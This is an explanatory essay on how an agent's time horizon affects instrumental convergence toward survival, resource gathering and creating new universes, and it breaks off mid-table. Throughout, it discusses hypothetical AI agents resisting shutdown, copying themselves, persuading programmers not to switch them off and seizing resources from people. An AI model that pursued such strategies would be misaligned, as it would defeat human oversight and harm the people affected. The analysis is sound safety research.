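# How time horizons shape instrumental convergence on survival, resources and the creation of new universes

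## What instrumental convergence says, and what a time horizon is

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, above all staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a machine that makes paperclips, one that searches for the proof of a theorem and one that keeps a room clean all run on electricity, and each achieves nothing more once someone switches it off. Each therefore does better if it keeps running and has a secure supply of energy, and someone could guess this without knowing what the machines were for.

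The idea comes from the theory of advanced artificial intelligence, where writers use it to argue that a system with a harmless-looking goal may still behave harmfully. The strength of the argument depends on how much the agent cares about the distant future, which short statements of the idea tend to leave out. If the cleaning machine's job ends in an hour, it has a use for a full battery but not for a power station.

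### Goals, utility and policies

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses its actions by their likely effects, whatever the system is made of. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The cleaning machine's final goal is a clean room, and a charged battery is an instrumental goal. Saying that the machine "wants" a charged battery means only that it pursues one because that helps it clean the room, and doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

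Theorists usually write a final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a fully clean room scores 1, a half-clean room 0.5 and a dirty room 0. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. If the machine starts at once, on a low battery, it has a 60% chance of finishing and a 40% chance of stopping halfway, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it charges first, it has a 90% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of running out of time with the room still dirty, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. It therefore charges first, although electricity is not part of its utility function.

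A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the highest total value possible for a given goal. Most claims about convergence are about optimal policies, or about the best policies an agent could actually find.

### From a list of drives to a thesis

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the first systematic version of the argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, named four "natural drives" of self-improving systems, efficiency and self-preservation among them. A longer list followed from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings the next year. On that list, sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to:

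- model their own operation and improve themselves
- state their goals as explicit utility functions, and act as rational economic agents
- protect those utility functions from modification
- protect their measurement of utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

Omohundro's running example is a chess robot. In his 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot resists shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off. The item about measurement describes a robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can score most easily by raising the number without playing. Raising the number gains it nothing if the function refers to games won in the world.

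Omohundro used "drive" to mean one of the "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the word misleading, since it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most people file a tax return, which averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, without having a drive to file it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the idea without the psychology and gave it its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that attaining any of several instrumental values (instrumental goals, in the terms above) would raise the chances of an agent achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology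 and resource acquisition.

The two lists overlap heavily but do not match. Omohundro expected systems to remove as many of their own irrationalities as their resources allowed, because irrational preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for no gain. Bostrom thought this too strong, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them. Both lists include self-improvement in some form. Lawfare's more recent *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* objects that the incentives facing a capable, goal-seeking system are more complicated than those in the classic argument.

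Bostrom's wording also doesn't distinguish between a means that helps and a means that an agent would choose. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. Buying it may be better than staying at home, but that gives you no reason to buy it when a $400 ticket also gets you there. Arbital therefore uses a stricter definition, which considers every short computer program that could serve as a workable utility function and the best policy an agent could find for each one. A kind of strategy is convergent if, say, at least 90% of those best policies belong to it. Nobody has carried out this count, and the 90% is arbitrary, as Arbital acknowledges. But the definition makes clear that the claim is about most goals, not all of them. For example, someone whose goal is to make paperclips without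 superconductors will not build superconductors, however useful they are to everybody else.

### Why the orthogonality thesis matters

Bostrom paired convergence with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. A system could excel at all three even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach.

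If orthogonality holds, we can't infer an agent's goal from its competence, and convergence becomes one of the few ways left to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do. Shared means would be little cause for worry if high intelligence brought good values with it, since agents would then use their resources well. Together, orthogonality and convergence imply that a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. People could be both a resource and a threat to such a system.

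Orthogonality in Bostrom's sense is a claim about what is possible, so it does not establish which goals real systems will have or how hard it would be to give them a chosen goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a stronger claim: systems built with current methods could in practice end up with an enormous variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict. That claim is empirical and needs its own evidence.

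Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that it need not be unintelligent, because the man could still plan flawlessly for what he does care about. By the same reasoning, a very intelligent agent could care about nothing after next Friday, or could care about the year one billion as much as about tomorrow. How far ahead an agent's concern extends is part of its final goal, and its intelligence does not determine it.

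The arguments for particular means already depend on the agent's time horizon. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's view, lists longer use of resources as one reason for an agent to acquire them quickly. Neither argument specifies how long the horizon must be.

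### Discounting

A time horizon is how far ahead outcomes still matter to an agent's choices. The usual way to give an agent a time horizon is discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.90 if it is ten steps away, 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away, and 0.00004 if it is a thousand steps away. The equivalent continuous discount rate is ρ = −ln γ, here about 0.01 per step.

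The effective horizon of such an agent, a rough measure of how far ahead it looks, is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same to the agent as 100 such rewards at full value. The horizon grows fast as γ nears 1, from 10 steps at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100, though less than 1% lies beyond step 500. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers a shorter measure, the number of steps that hold half the weight. For γ = 0.95 the two measures give 20 steps and about 14, in line with Hutter's remark that such an agent cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. The horizon in calendar time depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps is a century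 if a step is a year, and less than two minutes if a step is a second.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) includes two common readings of γ. It can express a preference for earlier rewards, like an interest rate, or a risk that everything ends, with a chance of 1−γ at each step whatever the agent does. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that on the risk reading, the effective horizon is the expected time until the end. The arithmetic is identical, but the difference matters for survival because the risk reading may be inaccurate if the agent's own actions affect when the end comes. An agent that discounts only because someone might shut it down can lengthen its horizon by making shutdown less likely, whereas being safer doesn't lengthen the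 horizon of an agent that simply prefers early rewards.

### Four kinds of horizon

Exponential discounting, the kind just described, is only one way to treat the future. An agent may instead not discount at all, have a fixed end date after which nothing counts, or have a horizon that moves forward with it, so that it always looks, say, two steps ahead.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use a small game to show how differently these agents behave. At each step the agent can wait or claim a reward, but it can claim only once. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it.

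| Kind of horizon | How much a future reward counts | When the agent cashes in |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Fully, however late | There is no best time |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 to the power of the delay | Step 3, for 3/4 |
| Fixed end date at step 10 | Fully up to step 10, then not at all | Step 10, for 10/11 |
| Moving horizon of two steps | Fully at this step and the next, then not at all | Never |

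For the exponential discounter, cashing in at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 as valued from the start, so it waits until step 3, where the value is highest. The agent with a fixed end date waits until the last step within its horizon.

The agent that does not discount has no optimal policy, because whatever step it picks, the next one would have been better. Hutter uses nearly the same game to show that, as the agent's lifespan goes to infinity, its policy approaches waiting forever and earning nothing. Going without discounting can still work, but only if future rewards shrink enough to keep their total finite.

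With a moving horizon the agent also ends up with nothing, but for a different reason. At step 1 it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 its horizon has moved to include step 3, where it could collect 3/4, so it decides to wait again. This repeats at every step, and it never carries out its plan to collect. People do something similar when they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such reversals exactly when the weights it uses later are its original weights, all multiplied by the same constant. Exponential discounting and a fixed end date meet this condition, but a moving horizon does not. These reversals are not always a serious problem. Game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead, and this seldom hurts their play much.

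The agent with the fixed end date has fewer steps left to care about as time passes. At step 9 of 10 it has two, while the exponential discounter and the moving-horizon agent still look as far ahead as they did at step 1.

Many current reports on AI progress use "time horizon" in a different sense, as a measure of ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the phrase for the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses it the same way. This measure doesn't show how far into the future a system's goals extend. A system could finish tasks that take an expert a week and still be indifferent to everything that happens afterwards.

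The convergence claim raises three questions. The first is whether every goal favours the same extreme strategy. In its strongest form, the claim is that every goal does, and that the strategy is to create new universes. The second is what a shorter horizon changes, and whether it weakens the reasons for survival and for gathering resources equally. The third is whether, if agents with different goals do share the same means, we can infer anything about what they will value for its own sake.

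## Why long-term goals favour survival and resources

The informal argument for instrumental convergence has four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal about how things will stand later, not only now.
2. Actions that the agent could take later would help to bring that outcome about.
3. To take those actions, the agent must still be operating and must have energy, materials and other means. Agents with very different goals need the same ones.
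4. The agent therefore has a reason to secure those means first.

Bostrom argues, roughly, that an agent that survives into the future can often act then to make its goal more likely to be achieved. This gives it a reason to try to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Each step can fail. A goal about the present moment gives no reason to secure anything for later. An agent may also be able to start a process that needs nothing more from it, as many fish release their eggs into the sea and play no part in raising the young. The last step gives the agent a reason, but other reasons may outweigh it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, dispute how much we can predict from this step.

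Self-protection can at most make an agent certain to survive, whereas more energy or matter may always be useful. An agent could therefore have a strong reason to stay in operation but only a weak reason to gather more resources than it needs to keep itself safe.

### Survival, or a good enough successor

A goal about the future requires something to keep pursuing it, but not necessarily the same machine. Suppose a cleaning machine has a 90% chance of finishing a room, and a newer machine with the same goal has a 95% chance. If they have only one battery, the old machine best serves its own goal by handing over the battery and switching off. If the newer machine would polish the windows instead, the old one has a reason to keep the battery.

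Bostrom makes the same point about software that can copy itself and move between computers. For such an agent, preserving one particular body or program may matter little, and keeping its goal in existence matters more. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, which lists means that would serve most goals, includes making a copy elsewhere and creating successors, as well as persuading programmers not to shut the system down. An agent would not keep even its goal in all circumstances. Bostrom notes that it might adopt the keeping of promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it.

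So the strength of an agent's reason to survive depends on how what it expects if it continues compares with what it expects if it stops. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that either option can look better to the agent. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight at the start and then shifting weight towards those that predict its observations well. It picks the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

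The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, which leaves 0.1 unaccounted for. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies, by which they mean that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. They prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody wrote a value for death into AIXI. The 0 follows from how AIXI adds up rewards. (*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions, treats death as one interpretation of the missing probability.)

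Whether death's value of 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. Martin and colleagues prove that, in this case, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment will never take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if another action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the same agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

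Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.4 at each of ten more steps, with no discounting. Living is worth 4 and dying 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally, but here the value of death stays at 0. If the designers also gave the agent an explicit reward of −1 for each step after death, dying would be worth −10 and the agent would avoid it again. With twenty steps left instead of ten, living would be worth 8 under the original rewards and −12 under the lowered ones. When the rewards all have the same sign, a longer horizon strengthens the agent's existing preference, whether that is for living or for dying.

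*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that has the same structure but doesn't involve rewards. In it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. The agent then reliably prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and tries to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. To conclude that most agents would resist shutdown, we must also assume that most of them expect their goals to go better if they keep running. That is plausible for many goals about the future but not for all, since a machine whose only goal was to use as little electricity as possible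 would switch itself off.

Having a reason to avoid death also doesn't make an agent good at avoiding it. AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death at each step, which is 10% in one and zero in the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. The probability it gives that hypothesis falls to about 11% after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50, even if the hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero for the actions it actually takes. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, because if it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

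They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that a system would destroy itself once it became competent enough, but they accept that a system seeking its own destruction would also be dangerous. They warn that agents that could run on a real computer may behave differently from AIXI.

### Resources in a universe of regions

The informal argument that agents would seek resources is that money, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects this with a formal definition of power, arguing that such resources make an agent more effective at whatever ends it sets itself. This gives some support to the claim that agents with many different goals would acquire them. But an agent might already have plenty of resources, or might have to take more from someone else. In *Formalizing Convergent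 Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to find out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone.

They divide a universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and it may keep some back. It then chooses an action in each region from those that the resources placed there allow. The action changes the region's state and determines what the agent gets back, which may be less than it put in, the same, or more. A resource is anything that makes actions possible, including a technology or a spacecraft that the agent needs to act in a distant region. Halting needs no resources, so it is always possible.

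The agent assigns each region a number based only on that region's final state, and its utility is the sum of these numbers. Because only final states count, the agent loses nothing by waiting. It knows what every action will do and follows the best possible strategy. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same number to every state the region could be in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that never uses resources up and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are their example, because panels eventually return more energy than it takes to make them, although the formal definition is stricter and requires the agent to have its resources back after every step. They prove three results:

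- If a cheap lunch in a region fits in with an optimal strategy, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then some optimal strategy takes resources from it.
- If those resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

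The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the informal argument obvious. The model is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit.

An example in the Bit Universe has two regions, A and B, of four bits each. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It scores one point for every 1 in region A at the end and nothing for region B. Region A starts as 0000 and region B as 1111, and the agent starts with no energy.

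If the agent leaves B alone, it can score at most 2 points, by burning two of A's bits and using the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits of B instead, it can turn all of A into 1s and score 4 points. So B ends as XXXX, even though the agent's goal doesn't refer to B.

Now suppose the agent also gets some credit for each 1 left in B.

| Points for each 1 in B | Best total without burning B | Total after burning all of B | Best choice |
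|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Burn B |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4 | Burn B |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 4 | Leave B alone |

The agent's choice switches at 0.5 points per 1, where the four 1s in B are worth exactly the 2 points that their energy would add in A. Even the agent in the last row leaves B alone only because B was already in the state the agent likes best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in any region the agent cares about, so this agent would not have kept the pattern 1010, which has two 0s, even if B's inhabitants had preferred it.

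The example also shows how the value of resources depends on time. The agent must burn a bit before it can use the energy, and it can change only one bit of A per step. If someone stopped it after three steps, it could score 2 points with or without B. It gains from burning B only if it has at least four steps.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue from the model that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The three general results are weaker, establishing only that the agent takes something from the region. In the Bit Universe, the agent takes nearly everything because there is always another 0 to change, so each further unit of energy is useful.

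The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere is not enough, because an agent can take those resources and Earth's too. If the example had 25 regions like A instead of one, the agent would score 50 points by leaving B alone and 52 by burning it. The agent would leave Earth alone only if extracting Earth's resources used up more than they are worth. Bensinger (2015) includes this condition in a summary of the paper in *From the MIRI Blog*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that Earth meets the condition, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Those figures indicate what the resources might be worth, but they don't include what an agent would use up in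 taking them from people who object.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but argues that their assumptions are too narrow to tell us much about real systems. An agent will unsurprisingly mistreat what it cares nothing about. But the weights on the regions come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could put a large weight on the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region. The agent is also very simple, because it adds up utilities and accepts any trade that raises the total. A more sophisticated agent might have bounded utility, be averse to risk, or refuse certain acts whatever the gain. Finally, taking some resources from a region is far from taking enough to leave its people powerless.

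Thorstad is right that the model can't show what weights real systems will have. But even a large weight would keep the region's inhabitants safe only if the agent's utility function matched what they value, because the agent would shape the region according to that function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent never makes mistakes and that it stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death or its need for computing power only by adding special rules. The model therefore supports the argument about resources much better than the argument about survival.

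### From nearby matter to distant galaxies

The argument about resources applies to distant ones as well as nearby ones. Arbital gives the example of an AI that, because of a design error, has the goal of filling as much matter as possible with one tiny pattern. Such an agent would acquire matter, usable energy and computing power, defend them, and build general-purpose factories. It would then send out self-replicating probes, because the vast majority of resources are far away. None of these steps depends on what the pattern is. Arbital argues for these strategies but does not prove them, and the heading of its list describes them only as plausibly or probably convergent.

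The agent would have a reason to send its probes quickly, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach and stars burn fuel that the agent could have used. Competitors might also reach these resources first.

What the agent does on arrival depends on where its goal applies. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, can make them in the distant galaxy, even if no signal from there ever gets back. If it wants as many as possible on Earth, it has to bring the matter home, so it can use only galaxies that allow a return journey. A goal confined to one place can therefore still give an agent a reason to collect resources from across the universe, but it requires a longer horizon. With a galaxy 100 million light years away, the first paperclip made there is at least 100 million years off, and the first one made on Earth from its matter is at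 least 200 million years off. An agent that cares only about the next century has no reason to pursue either.

### Where the argument weakens

Both of those goals are quantity-sensitive because more is always better, as with paperclips. Arbital's exception to the reasoning about distant galaxies is a goal that is confined to one place and can be fully satisfied, such as a clean room. Cleaning a room takes a limited amount of energy, and once it is clean, a second galaxy would not further the goal.

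Goals that can be fully satisfied weaken the argument less than one might expect. Suppose the agent in the two-region example gets no credit for more than two 1s in A. It can reach its maximum of 2 points whether or not it burns B, so it has no reason to burn B and no reason to spare it. If its attempts to change bits sometimes failed, the extra energy from B would make two successes more likely, and it would again have a reason to burn B. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a related worry about an agent that accepts any plan good enough to pass some threshold, since a plan to build a powerful maximising agent to do the job would pass.

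Conflict matters because most of the resources within easy reach belong to someone. In the model, the agent trades with others only as long as trade brings in more than force would. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, likewise treats the expected utility of cooperation compared with that of aggression, which may succeed or fail, as the key factor. Suppose an agent values winning a conflict at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 40. It does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 40%. If cooperating were worth 95, it would need a chance above 95%. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy.

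An agent with a long horizon can wait, so it loses little by cooperating until it is nearly certain to win, and Arbital lists this as a convergent strategy. Such patience could postpone a conflict for a long time without removing the reason for it. Arbital also classes keeping living things alive to trade with them as probably not convergent, but that follows only if the agent is already strong enough to take what it would otherwise have to buy.

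The argument is weakest for agents that value others for their own sake. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, and a means to one may harm another. Whether the agent then seizes resources or resists being switched off depends on the weight of each goal. In the two-region example, a weight of 0.6 on each bit of B was enough to protect B, but 0.2 was not.

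## Creating new universes as a shared strategy

A version of the claim that every goal favours creating universes appeared on the online forum LessWrong, in a thread about a paper on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. One commenter, reasoning from AIXI, suggested that agents with an infinite horizon would all end up gaining as much computing power as they could and using it to simulate and predict universes. Superintelligent agents would therefore create many simulated universes "regardless of their final goal evaluation criteria". The commenter added that an agent's final goal might matter only for choosing the new universes' properties.

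The comment gives the conclusion without the reasoning. The reasoning is easiest to reconstruct for an agent with a quantity-sensitive goal, such as making paperclips:

1. The agent does not discount and has no end date, so a result counts fully however late it comes.
2. The matter and energy it can ever reach are finite, which limits how much it can make.
3. A new universe would contain matter and energy beyond that limit.
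4. So the agent can always do better by making new universes, and it should rank this above every other use of its resources.

Physics supports the limit on resources well. It is much less clear that anyone could make a universe, or that the extra matter would serve the agent's goal.

### How much an agent could reach

The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends about 46.5 billion light years in every direction, so less than 5% of its volume is reachable.

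At the measured average density, the reachable part of the universe contains about 7 × 10^51 kilograms of ordinary matter. Converting all of it into energy would yield about 6 × 10^68 joules. Fusing its hydrogen into helium, as stars do, would yield about 3 × 10^66 joules, roughly what 20 billion trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. These figures are upper limits, because no spacecraft can travel at the speed of light and much of the matter is thin gas between galaxies. An agent that turned all of this matter into one-gram paperclips would have about 7 × 10^54 of them and no matter left to make more.

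### Simulated universes

The LessWrong comment was about universes simulated on computers. *Dreams of AIXI*, a post on the same forum, argues for the idea at more length. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as models of its environment describe whole universes, so an agent that ran them all would create those universes inside its computer. The post concludes that any sufficiently powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, will create many simulated universes, because it uses simulation to predict what its actions will do.

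A long reply to the post objects that our universe is far too small for this. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Erasing one bit of information in a computer as cold as present-day empty space takes at least 2.6 × 10^−23 joules, so all the energy in reachable matter would be enough for about 2 × 10^91 erasures. There are more programs than that with a length of 305 bits, which is about as much information as 38 typed characters. An agent could run more programs by waiting for space to cool or by using computers that erase less, but doubling the number it could run would allow for only one more bit of length.

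A practical agent would approximate instead. To decide whether to build a bridge, it needs a model of the river and the steel, not of every star. It would stop adding detail once more accuracy was worth less than the computing power it took. Prediction therefore gives most agents a reason to run some simulations, but not to run as many universes as possible.

Simulations also use up this universe's resources and can't add to them, though they could be an efficient use for some goals. If an agent wants as many happy minds as possible, and simulated minds can be happy, a kilogram of computer might support more of them than a kilogram of anything else. The same reply denies that simulated minds would be conscious, but calls this a minority view on the forum. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from simulated paperclips unless its goal counts them.

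### The physics of child universes

Some physical theories allow a new region of space to form from ours, expand and separate from it. Physicists call such a region a child universe or baby universe. It would have its own space and matter, so it could add to the total amount of both.

The starting material is a false vacuum, a state in which space has a high energy density that it can lose only slowly. The cosmologist Alan Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains its behaviour with a chamber and a piston. If you pull the piston out until the volume doubles, a false vacuum keeps the same energy density instead of thinning out like an ordinary gas, so the chamber contains twice as much energy. The extra energy came from whoever pulled the piston, who must have pulled against an inward force, so the false vacuum has negative pressure. In general relativity,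 pressure contributes to gravity, as mass does, and a negative pressure this large makes gravity repel. The region expands exponentially, and its energy grows in proportion to its volume. When the false vacuum decays, this energy turns into hot particles.

According to inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, our own universe went through such an expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second. This doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because negative gravitational energy offsets the energy of the matter.

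A universe could therefore grow from a small seed. Guth estimates that, at the energies typical of grand unified theories, which try to unite three of the fundamental forces, the seed would need about 10 kilograms of false vacuum in a region 10^−24 centimetres across. A proton is more than a hundred billion times wider. No technology can produce anything near that density.

Andrei Linde's *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* shows that a denser seed of a new universe can be lighter. A region must exceed a certain width to inflate, and that width shrinks as the energy density rises. Quadrupling the density halves the minimum width, which reduces the volume to an eighth and the total energy to half. At the highest densities Linde considers, a seed would need a mass of only a few hundred-thousandths of a gram.

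The new universe would not engulf the laboratory. Seen from outside, the pressure pushes the bubble's wall inwards, so the bubble cannot expand into our space. Instead it makes new space on the other side of a wormhole, a narrow throat that connects it to us briefly and then closes. According to *Stability, Singularities and Mass Thresholds in Child Universe Production* (Ansoldi, 2007), an observer in the parent universe would see at most a black hole form. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) contrasts this with a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread through the parent universe and consume it.

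The main obstacle is getting the bubble started. Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, proved that a spherical bubble of false vacuum in otherwise nearly flat space can grow beyond a critical size only if it came from an initial singularity. An initial singularity is a point where the known laws of physics break down, like the big bang in the classical theory. Guth remarks that none appear to be available today. The proof assumes a condition on energy that almost all theories of matter satisfy if quantum effects are ignored.

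*Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (Farhi, Guth and Guven, 1990) explores a possible way round the obstacle using quantum effects. The maker would start with a bubble that doesn't require a singularity but is too light to become a universe. Normally it would grow to a maximum size and collapse. But quantum objects sometimes tunnel, meaning they pass through barriers they don't have the energy to climb over. The small bubble might tunnel into a larger bubble of the same mass, which would then inflate.

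Farhi and colleagues could not resolve the problems in their calculation. One of their two methods was flawed, and the other involved an intermediate geometry that isn't a proper space in the mathematical sense. They conjectured that their estimate was still correct, and Guth reports that another group reached the same answer with a different method. At grand unified energies, the estimated probability is so small that Guth considers it effectively zero in a laboratory. He thinks success might be possible at energies near the Planck scale, where gravity becomes as strong as the other forces.

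Linde also doubted two of the calculation's assumptions. The first is that the wall of the bubble is very thin, and he knew of no case where that would hold in the standard versions of inflation. The second is that a small bubble already exists. The only known way to make one is by heating, which would fill it with hot particles whose energy far exceeds that of the false vacuum, so it would behave quite differently from the bubble in the calculation. Using a different method, Linde estimated that the chance of success is not completely negligible only in certain theories of inflation, and only at temperatures approaching the Planck scale.

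*Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) also points out that as the mass of the initial bubble goes to zero, the original space seems to play no part in creating the new universe. If so, it is unclear in what sense anyone in the original space would have made it.

Later work has proposed other seeds. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) reviews at least two approaches that would not need a singularity. One candidate is a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. It might inflate if a particle accelerator gave it enough energy. In their 2018 review, Ansoldi and colleagues note that nobody has found a monopole, or the exotic matter with negative mass that other proposals need. Accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the necessary energy, but only if certain predictions of string theory are correct.

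### What the maker would control

Success might also be impossible to confirm, because a child universe would look like an ordinary tiny black hole from outside. The two might give off radiation at different rates, which is one proposed way to tell them apart.

According to Linde, the maker could not draw energy from the new universe, because that would violate the conservation of energy. The maker could not enter it either, because it is microscopically small and extremely dense at first and disconnects later. In *How to create a universe*, McCabe gives a geometric reason why the maker could not enter: no path at or below the speed of light leads from the region inside the black hole to the region where the bubble is inflating.

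The maker could hardly shape the new universe, because inflation stretches space so much that it wipes out the details of the starting conditions. If someone wrote a message on the seed, Linde says, the inhabitants would "live in a corner of one letter" for billions of years. The only exception he found is that the maker might be able to select the new universe's physical laws, such as the masses of its particles, by choosing the right temperature, pressure and fields.

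Linde's results imply a trade-off between making universes easily and controlling them. Inflation that starts at a very high energy density continues forever and produces endless regions with every possible set of laws, so the maker cannot control the outcome. If it starts at a lower density, the laws stay as the maker set them. But a low-density seed has to be larger, and Linde finds that it is much less likely to form.

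An agent that can't choose what a new universe will contain may gain nothing from creating one. Suppose an agent scores one point for each paperclip, loses one point for each staple, and expects a typical universe to contain equal numbers of both. A new universe of any size is then worth zero to it, and making one would waste the equipment. The reachable universe may be worth far more, because the agent can make paperclips and prevent staples there.

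### Six goals

The claim is that creating universes is the best strategy for any goal. The table shows whether this holds for six goals, assuming for now that creation is possible and that the number of universes is finite. "Typical" contents are those that would arise without the maker's influence.

| Final goal | If the contents are typical | If the maker can choose the contents |
|---|---|---|
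| As many paperclips as possible, anywhere | Favours creation | Strongly favours creation |
| As many paperclips as possible on Earth | Slightly against | Slightly against |
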